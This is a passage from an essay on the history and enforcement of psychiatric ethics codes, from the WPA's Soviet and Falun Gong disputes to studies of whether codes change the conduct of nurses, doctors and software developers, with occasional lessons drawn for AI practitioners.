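- beneficence, which means acting for the patient's good
- respect for patients' autonomy
- non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm
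- improving standards of care and practice
- using psychiatric expertise to serve society.

Autonomy thus returned to the text as a principle 37 years after the WPA had removed the word.

The Code's clause on interrogation has a separate origin. The Declaration of Madrid had banned taking part in torture, which left psychiatrists free to help with interrogations that the authorities did not regard as torture. Pérez Sales (2018) describes a WPA statement that closed this gap by barring psychiatrists from any procedure linked to the interrogation of a detainee, though they could still examine detainees to document ill-treatment. The General Assembly approved the statement in October 2017 after two years of consultation. The Code includes a similar ban, with an exception for examinations that a court or the detainee's lawyer has authorised.

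The Code took about nine years to develop, partly because of how the World Psychiatric Association makes decisions. Under its *By-Laws* (2020), a society with more than 25,000 members has 60 votes in elections, but every society has one vote on ethical matters. An ethics text therefore has to satisfy many small societies working under very different laws, and the drafters inserted "in accordance with local law" where those laws conflicted. A code for AI practitioners could not take that long, because in the nine years to 2026 the field went from the first paper on the transformer to today's large language models, which are built on it.

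The table compares how the four texts deal with the problems that the Soviet cases raised.

| Text | When psychiatrists may treat someone by force | Appeals | Political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The patient cannot express wishes or, through illness, cannot see their own best interest or is a severe threat to others | An independent body must review every case | No compulsory treatment of people who are not ill |
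| 1983 | The patient cannot judge their own interest, and serious impairment is otherwise likely | Psychiatrists tell patients what appeals exist | No use of professional tools once the absence of illness is established |
| 1996 | Withholding treatment would endanger a life | No provision, though psychiatrists may need to seek legal counsel | No part in torture |
| 2020 | Less restrictive care would not be safe and adequate | No provision | No part in political abuse, torture or interrogation |

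The WPA calls the 2020 Code's wording on abuse its strongest yet. This is fair insofar as the Code is the first of the four to explicitly forbid "the abuse of psychiatry for political purposes". It also states that psychiatrists should oppose requests to report patients' anti-government ideas. In *Comparing the World Psychiatric Association and European Psychiatric Association Codes of Ethics*, Sansone, Tyano and colleagues (2024) find that it covers political abuse and the death penalty more extensively than the European code. Two of them sat on the WPA's ethics committee, but the texts of the two codes support their finding.

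However, the 2020 Code is less strict than the Declaration of Madrid on forced treatment. It accepts treatment without consent for the sake of the patient's health, while the European code requires a tangible risk to somebody's safety. The 2024 edition of the WPA's manual misprints the 2020 Code's sentence, breaking it off after "patients' health" and resuming it in the next numbered clause.

The World Psychiatric Association's documents appear to disagree about whether Madrid still applies. *Position Statements and Guidelines*, a page on its website, describes Madrid as "superseded", whereas the Code keeps all the earlier declarations as adjuncts. The By-Laws mostly resolve this. A society that wants to join must adhere to the current ethical standards specified in the manual, and the ethics committee uses the same standards to investigate complaints. The manual's appendix of ethical documents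 includes the Code but not Madrid. Madrid is therefore no longer the test for membership and complaints, but psychiatrists can still consult it on subjects that the Code leaves out, such as organ donation.

### Was the code a response to lobotomy and electroconvulsive therapy?

General accounts sometimes present the Declaration of Hawaii as psychiatry's response to its most notorious treatments, such as lobotomy. In a lobotomy, a surgeon cuts connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. Some patients became calmer, but many became apathetic or could no longer look after themselves, and some died. Psychosurgery is the broader term for brain operations meant to change a person's mental state or behaviour.

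In electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), doctors pass an electric current through the brain to cause a short seizure. Ugo Cerletti and Lucio Bini first used it in Rome in 1938. Early patients had no anaesthetic, and the convulsions could break their bones. Doctors now give a general anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant. Unlike lobotomy, ECT is still used, mainly for severe depression. It is often effective for this, but it can cause memory loss.

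Neither the 1977 Declaration nor the texts of 1983, 1996 and 2020 name lobotomy or electroconvulsive therapy. The Madrid Declaration's rules for specific situations cover psychotherapy and organ transplants, so the WPA could have included the two treatments there. The nearest provision in the 2020 Code is that psychiatrists should avoid interventions until there is evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. The 1977 Declaration's origins in the Soviet political cases, which Kosenko and Steger documented, also suggest that neither treatment played a part.

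The timing is especially hard to reconcile with lobotomy as a cause. Surgeons had largely abandoned the procedure by the end of the 1950s, so a code written in response would have come two decades late. The Soviet Union had banned lobotomy in 1950, so a declaration against it would have embarrassed several Western countries more than the Soviet Union, whose conduct the WPA was debating.

ECT is a better candidate, because it was highly controversial in the 1970s. The film *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (1975), in which a hospital uses ECT and a lobotomy to subdue a rebellious patient, reached a huge audience while Blomquist was writing his draft. One of the worst cases involved Ewen Cameron, whom the World Psychiatric Association's *Triennium Report 2020* (2023) lists as the association's president from 1961. In Montreal, Cameron gave patients extremely intensive courses of ECT and kept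 some asleep with drugs for weeks, in research that the US Central Intelligence Agency partly funded. The agency's role became public in 1977, after Blomquist had finished drafting.

Some of the 1977 wording fits these treatments. The World Psychiatric Association warned in the preamble about abuses of psychiatric "technology", and guideline 5 forbids any "procedure" against a patient's will unless the guideline's conditions are met. A psychiatrist who gave ECT to a competent, harmless patient who had refused it would have broken the code. General worries about consent may well have influenced the drafters, as they influenced American psychiatrists, whose own code followed demands that patients have more say in their care. But ECT was at most part of the background, and there is no good evidence that it prompted the code.

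### What did restrain these treatments

Lobotomy ended mainly because of new drugs. Chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic, came into use in the early 1950s. It let hospitals calm very disturbed patients without surgery, and the number of operations fell quickly.

Psychosurgery became controversial again around 1970, when some doctors proposed it as a treatment for violence. Doctors in Michigan planned an experimental operation to find out whether it would reduce the aggression of a man whom the state had confined for about 17 years. He had signed a consent form and two review committees had approved the plan, but a lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, went to court to stop it. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* (1973), the court ruled that people confined against their will could not give valid consent to such an operation. It reasoned that the risks were too great and too poorly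 understood, and that patients who depend on a hospital for their release are not free to refuse what its doctors want, a problem that later undermined the Declaration's presumed consent.

Oregon passed a law in 1973 that required a review board to approve psychosurgery, and California restricted both psychosurgery and ECT during the 1970s. The US Congress asked a national commission on research ethics to examine psychosurgery. In 1977 the commission reported evidence that some operations helped some patients and recommended allowing them under strict independent review, although many people had expected it to recommend a ban.

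In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 made psychosurgery conditional on the patient's consent and the agreement of a doctor from outside the case. Two other appointed people must also help confirm that the consent is genuine. The WPA removed independent checks from the Declaration that same year.

The Act was weaker on ECT, which doctors could give to a detained patient who refused it if an independent second doctor approved. In the 1999 forum that Sartorius introduced, Margaret Pedler of the mental health charity MIND objected that this applied even to patients who were capable of deciding. She also reported that compulsory admissions had risen by 45% between 1990–91 and 1995–96. She argued that some people find ECT helpful and others find it harmful, and that nobody can predict which it will be for a particular patient. MIND wanted a ban on ECT without fully informed consent,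 except in urgent cases where the patient lacked capacity and did not object. Parliament met part of this demand in 2007, when it gave patients with capacity the right to refuse ECT except in an emergency.

Clinical guidelines narrowed the use of ECT further. In 2003 the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which advises the health service in England and Wales, recommended it only for severe depression, catatonia and severe or prolonged mania, and generally only after other treatments had failed or when the patient's life was in danger.

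Unlike the WPA, courts, legislatures and health services could stop a planned operation, require a second doctor's signature or tell hospitals which patients should receive a treatment. Anyone who wants to stop AI companies from using a particular dangerous technique would therefore learn more from the Michigan court and the Mental Health Act than from the Declaration of Hawaii.

The WPA eventually addressed ECT by name. Between 2020 and 2023, one of its working groups produced a position statement, "The Use and Safety of Electroconvulsive Therapy", on one of 19 subjects the WPA lists for that period. Position statements present the WPA's views on matters relevant to mental health, but they don't bind individual psychiatrists. The WPA can issue one without reopening the Code, which is useful for treatments because the evidence on a treatment can change much faster than an ethical principle.

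### Chelmsford and Ward 10B

A treatment scandal did lead to a code in Australia and New Zealand. At Chelmsford, a private hospital in Sydney, the psychiatrist Harry Bailey and his colleagues practised "deep sleep therapy" from 1963 to 1979. They kept patients unconscious with barbiturates for days or weeks and gave many of them ECT during that time, often without their consent. In 1990 a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, linked 24 deaths to the treatment.

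Ward 10B was a psychiatric unit at the general hospital in Townsville, Queensland. Its director ran it as a therapeutic community, in which patients and staff share responsibility for life on the ward and for each other's treatment. This can be a respectable method, but a separate public inquiry condemned how the unit had treated its patients.

Chelmsford and Ward 10B appear to be the two services whose misconduct helped prompt the Australasian college's 1992 code, since Bloch and colleagues cite accounts of both. The code was one of several measures to raise standards and prevent misconduct. ECT, as one element of a treatment that was killing people, therefore played some part in the history of psychiatric codes, but in a regional code fifteen years after the Declaration of Hawaii.

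The code came too late to protect any of Bailey's deep-sleep patients. He had stopped the treatment 13 years earlier, and former patients and others had to campaign persistently to bring about the royal commission. The college has since revised its code about every five years. Bloch and colleagues could find revisions to only four of 15 national codes, and they suspect that some societies assume moral principles never change.

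A scandal does not always lead to a code. After the Second World War, the Japanese government subsidised private hospitals, many of them owned by psychiatrists, to care for thousands of homeless people with mental illness. The longer the patients stayed, the more the owners earned. After a textbook on psychiatric ethics appeared in Japanese in 2011, Japanese psychiatrists formed an ethics committee and compiled 14 moral principles. They soon decided they also needed a comprehensive code, but they were still considering it in 2020.

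## What happened when the code was broken?

Every society at the 1977 Honolulu congress could vote for the Declaration of Hawaii because it accused nobody. A British resolution censuring the Soviet Union passed the same assembly by only 90 votes to 88, and the delegates from Poland and Romania stayed away from the vote, according to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Left WPA Under Expulsion Threat*. If both delegations had voted with Moscow, the resolution could not have won a majority.

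An American proposal for a committee to review complaints of abuse in any country passed more comfortably, by 121 votes to 66. The Soviet delegates dismissed the charges as Cold War politics and said they had their own system of classifying mental illness. Some Western delegates were also reluctant, because they feared that the Soviet society would leave and that the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) would lose international standing without it. The Soviet society left within six years.

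### The review committee and the Soviet exit

The new committee could ask for information but not compel anyone to provide it. Western societies sent Moscow lists of patients they believed to be sane dissidents and asked for the records that justified keeping them in hospital. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* recounts that, after long negotiations, the Soviet society supplied only superficial details. Melvin Sabshin, then medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, told Psychiatric News that the Soviets consistently stonewalled the committee.

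Other societies were preparing to expel the Soviet society at the next congress, in Vienna. It resigned before the vote, in January 1983, complaining of a "slanderous campaign" and blaming the American and British societies in particular. (Kosenko and Steger date the exit to 1982.) Sabshin thought the Soviets would have narrowly lost the vote. By resigning, they avoided a formal verdict, and the committee lost what little influence it had over them.

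The WPA accepted the resignation in Vienna that July, along with those of the Czechoslovak and Bulgarian societies. An association source told UPI that the executive board had also voted to make Anatoly Koryagin an honorary member. Koryagin was a Soviet psychiatrist whom a court had imprisoned for investigating the political use of psychiatry. By raising the alarm about abuse, which Blomquist considered an essential duty, he had done more than the WPA's own Declaration required. The WPA honoured him for this but could do nothing to get him out of prison.

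The assembly also passed a resolution that the WPA would welcome the Soviet society back but expected "sincere cooperation and concrete evidence beforehand" that the political abuse was diminishing. At the same congress, the WPA deleted the Declaration's provision for an independent appeal body, one of the few provisions that could have produced such evidence.

The committee could review cases from any country, but by then it had reviewed only Soviet ones. Charles Durand, a Swiss psychiatrist, planned to bring it the case of Tibor Pakh, a Hungarian former lawyer. The Hungarian authorities had kept Pakh in a psychiatric institution from 1963 to 1971 with a diagnosis of "paranoid schizophrenia". Durand had examined him over three days in 1982 and found him in good mental health.

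### The return of 1989

In January 1988 Georgi Morozov of the Serbsky Institute still called the WPA's allegations unfounded, and said the Soviet society would not seek to return unless the WPA adopted a more "democratic" voting system. Health officials also wanted an apology. But over the next year and a half, the society negotiated secretly with the WPA's leaders, who were sympathetic to its return.

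In the spring of 1989, the WPA's Executive Committee voted 4 to 0 to readmit the society provisionally, as the Los Angeles Times' *Psychiatry Group May Readmit Soviets* reported. A team of American specialists had just spent two weeks in the Soviet Union interviewing patients and visiting hospitals, but had not finished its report, so the committee voted without the best evidence on whether the condition the WPA had set in 1983 had been met.

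The Americans concluded in their July report that most of the 27 patients they had interviewed had been detained for political reasons. They could not establish whether political abuse was continuing, but insisted that the system had not changed enough to prevent it from recurring. In September the American Psychiatric Association voted not to support readmission, because the leaders of Soviet psychiatry had not dissociated themselves from past abuses.

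The General Assembly met in Athens in October. The Soviet authorities had refused visas to members of the Independent Psychiatric Association, a new group in Moscow that exposed abuses, so Semyon Gluzman spoke in their place. He relied heavily on the Soviet press, which had printed a KGB colonel's confession to taking part in the psychiatric detention of sane dissidents. The official Soviet psychiatrists vehemently denied any political abuse. Yury Reshetov, a Foreign Ministry official who ran their meetings, conceded only that abuse "could have taken place".

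Western doctors then gave Reshetov, a diplomat, a choice between acknowledging political abuse and staying out of the WPA. He agreed to a statement that earlier political conditions had "created an environment in which psychiatric abuse occurred", including for political reasons. Human Rights Watch objected that the statement described the abuses as if nobody had committed them. The British psychiatrist James Birley told the assembly that Western delegates had negotiated the wording with Reshetov while the Soviet psychiatrists were out of the room. The psychiatrists, whose profession had made the diagnoses, only read the statement out.

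After nine hours of debate, and a warning that the translators would soon be leaving, the assembly readmitted the society by 291 votes to 45, with 19 abstentions. The WPA was to inspect Soviet psychiatry within a year. If it found continuing political abuse, a special assembly would consider suspending the society. The Soviets also agreed to a review of victims' cases. The assembly admitted the Independent Psychiatric Association as a full member without conditions, with six votes against. Koryagin, who by then lived in Switzerland, resigned from the WPA because he did not want to share an organisation with Soviet "criminals".

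### What ended the abuse?

The number of people known to be in Soviet psychiatric hospitals for political reasons stayed between 200 and 300 for many years before 1986, according to Human Rights Watch. Those years included the adoption of the Declaration, the censure and the Soviet exit. The figure shows no sign that the code or the threat of expulsion reduced the abuse, though it leaves out unknown cases and might have risen without the protests.

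The number of political prisoners fell once Mikhail Gorbachev's government began its reforms. The authorities quietly released about 70 activists in 1986 and 1987, and another 30 to 40 political prisoners in 1988 and 1989, during and after the negotiations over the American visit. Roughly two-thirds of these releases therefore came before the Soviet society began to negotiate its return.

Ahmed Okasha, a later president of the WPA, concluded that the improvement came from "regime change", not WPA pressure. He added in Psychiatric News' *WPA Continues to Pursue Concerns About Chinese Psychiatric Abuses* that the Soviet resignation had neither reduced malpractice nor protected psychiatrists who might have challenged their government. Okasha had a reason to play down what pressure could achieve, because he was defending his own decision not to expel another society, but the numbers support his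 main point.

Outside pressure influenced which patients the Soviet authorities released and when. Of the 33 patients who remained on the Americans' original list, the authorities discharged 17 before or during the visit. The team found five more people in hospital who had no mental disorder. The authorities still held them months later, but released four at the time of the Athens congress. The Foreign Ministry wanted the Soviet society back in the WPA, which gave the WPA leverage. It had none in 1983, when the Soviet government preferred to leave.

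Freedman, Halpern and Reddaway (1989) debated in The New York Review of Books whether the WPA had used this advantage well. The psychiatrists Alfred Freedman and Abraham Halpern thought the Soviets had met the 1983 conditions and that isolating them would not encourage further progress. Peter Reddaway, who had been on the American visit, replied that much of the cooperation was for show. The Soviet society had not published the admission at home, and its president had declared a well-known dissident psychotic in 1973. Reddaway and Gluzman would have kept the society out until it reformed.

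Reddaway made the stronger argument about sincerity. Soviet patients and doctors could not read the admission, so it was of little use to them. Even so, Reddaway acknowledged that the conditions and the independent association's entry into the WPA would help reformers. In Athens the WPA had something to offer the Soviet society, and it got more from the society in one night there than in the six years after Honolulu. The code had little to do with this, though van Voren credits the long dispute with making psychiatrists elsewhere pay more attention to patients' rights.

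### The complaints about Falun Gong

In July 1999 the Chinese government outlawed Falun Gong, a spiritual movement based on meditation and breathing exercises. Reports soon followed that the authorities were sending practitioners to psychiatric hospitals for refusing to give up their beliefs. In May 2000 a committee of the American Psychiatric Association urged the WPA to investigate, and in 2001 the Royal College of Psychiatrists called for a fact-finding visit. The College wanted the WPA to reconsider the Chinese society's membership if the visit confirmed political abuse.

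*The WPA World Congress in Yokohama and the issue of political abuse* (van Voren, 2002) reports that the WPA's leaders handled the proposal cautiously. They did not circulate the College's resolution until delegates arrived in Yokohama in August 2002, and they put it at the end of the agenda, where it shared 15 minutes with three other items. After several societies protested, the WPA's president instead presented a proposal from the Executive Committee, which also provided for an investigative mission but let the Committee choose the team and set the terms. The assembly adopted it, with only the College abstaining. Van Voren's organisation, which had campaigned for the inspection, was fairly satisfied, but he doubted that the WPA could meet its spring 2003 deadline.

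The WPA did not appoint the team until February 2004, after a Chinese vice-minister of health had apparently agreed to an independent investigation. One member was Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard. Stone (2004) writes in *The Plight of the Falun Gong* that the team planned to interview practitioners, their families and the psychiatrists who had treated them, and to examine medical records. He worried that people who cooperated might suffer reprisals and that the WPA could not protect them. In late March, days before the team was due in Beijing, the Chinese Society of Psychiatrists rejected the plan, now calling the matter a domestic criminal affair.

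Accounts differ on who cancelled the visit. Okasha wrote that the WPA "felt it prudent to suspend" it because the two sides disagreed about its terms. Psychiatric News' *WPA, Chinese Psychiatrists Agree On Psychiatry Abuse Charges* reported that the Chinese society had postponed it indefinitely, at its government's insistence, because it was to be more investigative than educational. Both accounts can be true, since the WPA could do little but suspend a visit that its hosts had refused. But Okasha's wording makes the refusal sound like a scheduling decision.

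### The joint statement of May 2004

Okasha and the president of the Chinese society issued a joint statement after meeting in New York that May. They acknowledged that some Chinese psychiatrists had "failed to distinguish between spiritual-cultural beliefs and delusions" and had misdiagnosed and mistreated people as a result. They blamed poor training and skills rather than systematic abuse. The Chinese society promised to educate its members and asked for the WPA's help.

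Poor training plausibly explained some cases. Falun Gong practitioners believe that their leader has placed a spinning wheel in their abdomens, and advanced practitioners say they can feel it turn. A psychiatrist who didn't know this teaching could in good faith mistake the belief for a delusion about the body. Stone found that Chinese psychiatrists had cited the wheel as obvious proof of psychosis.

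The pattern of admissions is much harder to explain this way. Stone and three research assistants had read hundreds of accounts before he joined the team. In some, the police rounded up practitioners and took them to hospital in groups. In others, practitioners came from labour camps, where Stone thought they might have been tortured. He concluded that provincial authorities had used hospitals to deal with stubborn practitioners, and that some psychiatrists had at least acquiesced.

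Stone had drafted three proposals for the New York meeting. The first two asked the Chinese society to acknowledge misdiagnosis and mistreatment. The third asked for a joint examination of the records of people admitted to hospitals at about the same time, which a WPA officer softened into an educational meeting. No proposal included the denial of systematic abuse, and Stone wrote that none of the evidence the team had reviewed would justify it.

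Harold Eist, who chaired the WPA's review committee and had helped negotiate the agreement, defended it as "real progress" and an unprecedented acknowledgement of abuse. He was judging his own work, but he also called China's refusal of the inspection a "bad decision". Arthur Kleinman, a Harvard psychiatrist and anthropologist specialising in China, thought that critics had exaggerated the charges and that many of the practitioners had been genuinely ill. He accepted that some abuse had occurred but attributed most of the poor treatment to a lack of expertise, and said a mission that resembled an "inquisition" would have harmed everyone.

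Abraham Halpern, who had argued for readmitting the Soviets in 1989, was one of the agreement's sharpest critics. He said that by giving up its investigation, the WPA had made its past "high-sounding declarations" against the misuse of psychiatry meaningless. His two positions are compatible because by 1989 the Soviet Union had let foreign psychiatrists examine patients and had released many of those patients, while China had allowed no independent examination.

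Halpern was right about the statement, even if Eist and Kleinman were right to keep talking. The WPA endorsed an explanation for the misdiagnosis that its own team had not been able to check. It could have recorded the admission of misdiagnosis without endorsing a cause.

A WPA delegation that included Stone finally went to Beijing in February 2005, for a meeting rather than an inspection. *The China Psychiatry Crisis* (Stone, 2005) describes a poor and marginal profession whose hospitals depended on paying patients. Stone was now convinced that the ministries in Beijing had not ordered the hospitalisation of Falun Gong practitioners, which is consistent with his earlier view that provincial authorities were responsible. But he relied largely on what Chinese psychiatrists told him while Falun Gong was still illegal, and he admitted that the delegation did not receive enough evidence to explain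 how practitioners had ended up in hospital.

Stone also learned that the Chinese society had only 800 members, while 14,000 doctors worked in the country's psychiatric hospitals. Even if the WPA had persuaded every member to follow its code, it would have reached fewer than 6% of those doctors. Reports of new abuses had fallen sharply by then. In 2004 Stone had attributed the decline partly to the success of the government's campaign, which left the government with less reason to worry about the movement.

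### What the WPA can do now

The WPA has since given its member societies a clearer duty to cooperate. Its by-laws of October 2020 require them to help the Committee on Ethics and Review investigate cases, and under the World Psychiatric Association's *Statutes* (2020) the WPA may expel a society that doesn't. The committee has a chair, a co-chair and three other members. The co-chair leads any task force that reviews an alleged abuse, and the WPA's president appoints up to four people to the task force after consulting the Executive Committee.

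The committee can recommend action against a society but cannot impose it. The Executive Committee must consult three other WPA bodies before it suspends a society. Expulsion requires a two-thirds majority, which is hard to reach, since the censure of 1977 won just over half the votes.

Each WPA member society now has one vote on ethical matters, including sanctions. Large societies evidently had several votes each in the votes on the Soviet Union, because delegates cast 178 votes in 1977 and 336 in 1989, and the WPA has only 147 member societies even now. The present rule protects small societies from domination by a few rich ones, but a government with many allies could also more easily gather the third of the votes needed to block an expulsion.

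The ethics committee of the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) can remove one of the association's officers for misconduct without a vote of the assembly, and it can publish its findings. The officer can appeal only to the WPA's Council. The WPA has this power because it controls the officer's post, but it does not control a hospital in Beijing or a doctor's job there.

A society can still resign at any time, as the Soviet one did.

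### The request to suspend the Russian society

On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) urged Russia to stop all military activities. Its *Message from the WPA Executive Committee* (2022) did not mention the Russian society's membership. Semyon Gluzman, who had spoken in Athens 33 years earlier against readmitting the Soviet society, was now president of the Ukrainian Psychiatric Association. He and his vice-president soon wrote an *Appeal to the WPA President and Executive Committee* (2022), which asked the WPA to suspend the Russian society because Russian psychiatrists "appear to be silently watching the slaughter".

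Unlike the charges against the Soviet and Chinese societies, this one in the letter did not allege that psychiatrists had misused diagnoses or treatment. Silence is also hard to judge from abroad. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread what the state regards as false information about its army, so psychiatrists who condemned the war risked prison. But a national society that will not criticise its government is unlikely to defend a member who does.

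The WPA had several ways to decide quickly. The Executive Committee could have suspended the society, or one-fifth of the member societies could have demanded an extraordinary assembly. The statutes also allow a vote by email when outside events make a decision urgent. It is unclear whether the WPA ever formally decided on the request. The World Psychiatric Association (2025) lists several responses to the war, including a joint statement with member societies, an online trauma resource centre and an initial donation of $2,000.

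The WPA's Secretary General, Petr Morozov (not Georgi Morozov of the Serbsky Institute), also had a conflict of interest. He was a vice-president of the Russian Society of Psychiatrists, according to PsyJournals.ru's profile *Peter V. Morozov*. As Secretary General, he sat on the Executive Committee, the body to which the Ukrainians had addressed their appeal. He held the post until he died on 17 July 2022, according to the World Psychiatric Association's *Obituary Professor Petr V. Morozov* (2022). He may have stood aside, but the Statutes' rules on suspension do not require an officer from the accused society to do so.

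European psychologists acted faster. On 1 June 2022, the member associations of the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations voted unanimously to expel the Russian Psychological Society, after a request from their Ukrainian colleagues. EFPA (2022) cited the federation's ethical principles, including respect for the rights and dignity of all people. The decision shows that a professional federation can expel a national member within months, but it doesn't show that expulsion changes anything in Russia.

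### Discipline by national societies

National societies could discipline individual psychiatrists, which the WPA cannot do, but Bloch and colleagues found only three that seemed to have used a code to investigate a member. The Russian society has a code but is not one of the three. The Chinese society is not among those for which they found a code.

Suppose a patient complains to the American Psychiatric Association, one of the three, that her psychiatrist told her employer about her illness. She gets a hearing, but the psychiatrist's colleagues run it, and the harshest penalty they can impose is ending the psychiatrist's membership.

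The Australasian college handed its investigations to a statutory body because they took too much labour and might not be fair to the accused. Volunteers have to collect evidence, hear both sides and reach a decision that will survive a legal challenge, and they often know the accused. An association of AI practitioners would have the same difficulties, and much of the evidence would belong to the companies its members worked for.

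The college's code remained useful after the college gave up investigations, because it states that other bodies may use it as a benchmark of satisfactory ethical behaviour. A regulator with legal powers can therefore apply standards that psychiatrists wrote. The Royal College of Psychiatrists in Britain takes a more awkward position. Its code "does not have the force of law", yet members must follow its principles "without variation or exception". Bloch and colleagues call positions like this ambiguous, and a member could fairly wonder what happens to someone who ignores the principles.

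### The gaps in enforcement

These cases reveal several separate weaknesses, and fixing one would leave the others in place:

- A society can resign before the vote on its expulsion, and the WPA then loses its influence over it.
- Investigators need the consent of the accused society and often of its government, which can withdraw it days before they arrive.
- The WPA cannot protect patients and doctors who give evidence.
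- The WPA can negotiate an agreed explanation of an abuse before anyone independent has established the facts.
- Officers of an accused society can hold senior posts in the body that has to judge it.
- No rule makes the WPA decide on a request for suspension by a fixed date or publish its reasons.
- Expulsion punishes a whole society, including members who opposed the abuse, while the psychiatrists responsible can keep their jobs.
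- Many doctors do not belong to any member society, as in China, so the WPA's sanctions cannot reach them.
- Most national societies have no code of their own, and most of those that do have one do not appear to have used it against a member.

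## Do ethics codes change what practitioners do?

A code that nobody enforces could still improve conduct if practitioners read it and took it seriously. Blomquist hoped for something like this when he wrote the Declaration of Hawaii to inform psychiatrists' consciences. Research on nurses, doctors, software developers and company employees gives limited support for that hope. Many practitioners do not know what their code contains, and an experiment on software developers found no effect from reading one. Codes that employers enforce seem to work better, though few studies have tested this.

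### Why the effect is hard to measure

Professions rarely adopt a code without other reforms. The Australasian college wrote its 1992 code after the Chelmsford and Townsville scandals, alongside other measures to raise standards. If Australian psychiatrists behaved better over the next ten years, the code might have caused the improvement, but so might the other measures, the fear of another royal commission or the retirement of the worst offenders. Bloch and colleagues found no studies that measured whether codes reduce psychiatrists' misconduct, and they attribute this to the difficulty of separating a code's effect from everything else that influences a decision.

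People also hide misconduct. Researchers can count complaints, but a good code may increase them, because patients who learn that a psychiatrist must not have sex with them are more likely to report one who does. Comparing hospitals with and without a code is little better, since a well-run hospital is probably more likely both to write a code and to employ honest staff.

Researchers usually ask practitioners what they think of their ethics code or what they would do in a hypothetical dilemma, but neither method measures their conduct.

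### Nurses and doctors

For *The Value of Nurses' Codes* (2006), Tadd, Clarke and colleagues held 49 focus groups with 311 nurses in Britain, Finland, Italy, Greece, Poland and the Netherlands. Outside Italy, most nurses barely knew what was in their code. One Greek nurse knew the code existed but had never read it, and a Dutch nurse with 30 years' experience had never heard professional codes mentioned in training or at work. Some nurses thought the contents were common sense, and others said that nurses were too tired after an eight-hour shift to read theory. The researchers concluded that in many countries the codes seemed to be "paper tigers".

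Some nurses found their code useful for standing up to other people. A Polish nurse said that relatives who wanted information about a patient accepted her refusal more readily when she cited the code. When managers wanted a British nurse to take charge of a 35-bed ward about six months after qualifying, the nurse used the code to object. This only works if the other person respects the code. A Dutch nurse preferred to cite the law, because a professional code would not impress a doctor.

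Besides ignorance of the code, nurses faced understaffing and fear. One Polish nurse knew she ought to talk to a patient for half an hour, but she was alone with 30 patients. A Finnish nurse recalled that doctors had lied in a patient's record and that the nurses had not dared to tell anyone. Better teaching of the code would not have solved either problem.

Focus groups record opinions, and some participants may have given the answers they thought respectable. Nurses who agree to spend an afternoon discussing codes are also probably more interested in them than most, so nurses in general may know even less. The researchers did not test whether the Italians, who knew their code well, treated patients any better. *Dutch Nurses' Views on Codes of Ethics* (2007) reports similar unfamiliarity among 39 nurses. This is probably the same sample that Tadd and colleagues interviewed, since both studies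 had 39 Dutch nurses and they share at least two researchers, although Bloch and colleagues count the samples separately.

Doctors from six countries gave similar answers about their codes of ethics in eleven focus groups. Bloch and colleagues report that the doctors had limited awareness of their codes and found state law and policy more relevant. The doctors valued the codes only when the codes matched their existing morals.

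Knowing the rules may not be enough to change behavior either. *Ethical aspects of physicians interactions with the pharmaceutical industry*, a thesis from the University of New South Wales, includes a national survey of physicians about guidelines on dealing with drug companies. In the survey, 84% of fellows (fully qualified specialists) knew of the guidelines, compared with 46% of trainees. The survey found no association between knowing about the guidelines and how readily physicians interacted with the industry. Only a quarter of the physicians responded, so the survey could have missed a real association.

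Nobody seems to have done comparable research on psychiatrists, and Bloch and colleagues say that systematic studies of psychiatrists' views are "sorely needed". They mention a survey in Israel in which most psychiatrists admitted knowing little about ethics. In Nepal, psychiatrists have partly blamed ethical shortcomings in their practice on the lack of a code of their own, which is a reason to want a code but not evidence that one would work.

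### The software experiment of 2018

Software developers are more like AI practitioners than nurses are. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international computing society, affects developers' ethical decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students, who received extra credit, and used a survey company to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

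Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as a lead developer. They read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas, called vignettes, and for each chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers based seven vignettes on questions that programmers had posted in an online forum and adapted four from an earlier study of business students. In one vignette, a developer could either download data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that reduced their emissions only during inspections.

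The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told 29 students and 49 professionals that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, showed them a brief version of it and gave them a link to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture.

The two groups did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. In the hard-drive vignette, for example, 84% of the professionals in each group chose to stay late. The researchers repeated the analysis without two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the page, and again found no difference.

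However, the groups were small. By a rough calculation, on a vignette that split opinion evenly, the two groups of professionals had to differ by almost 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, and the two groups of students by about 25. In the vignette on collecting user data, 52% of the students who saw the code chose the second option, compared with 35% of those who didn't, and even that gap could have been due to chance. A code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

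The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a code adds anything to a general statement about ethics. That is a harder test than comparing a code with nothing. Participants also said what they would do in an imaginary job, which they could not lose. The result gives good reason to doubt that a company can change its engineers' decisions by sending them a code to read. It is much weaker evidence about a code that engineers study for months and can lose their jobs for breaking. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university's news service, that it was admirable of the ACM to keep its code up to date, but that the profession now had to ask what would promote ethical behaviour.

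McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of real disasters might influence developers more than principles do. In the Volkswagen vignette, none of the 19 students who mentioned after the questionnaire that they recognised the scandal had been willing to write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 students had. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, and 42 of the 105 professionals would have written the software, including 21 of the 49 who had just seen the code of ethics. But the study did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may be more scrupulous to begin with.

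### Research on AI practitioners

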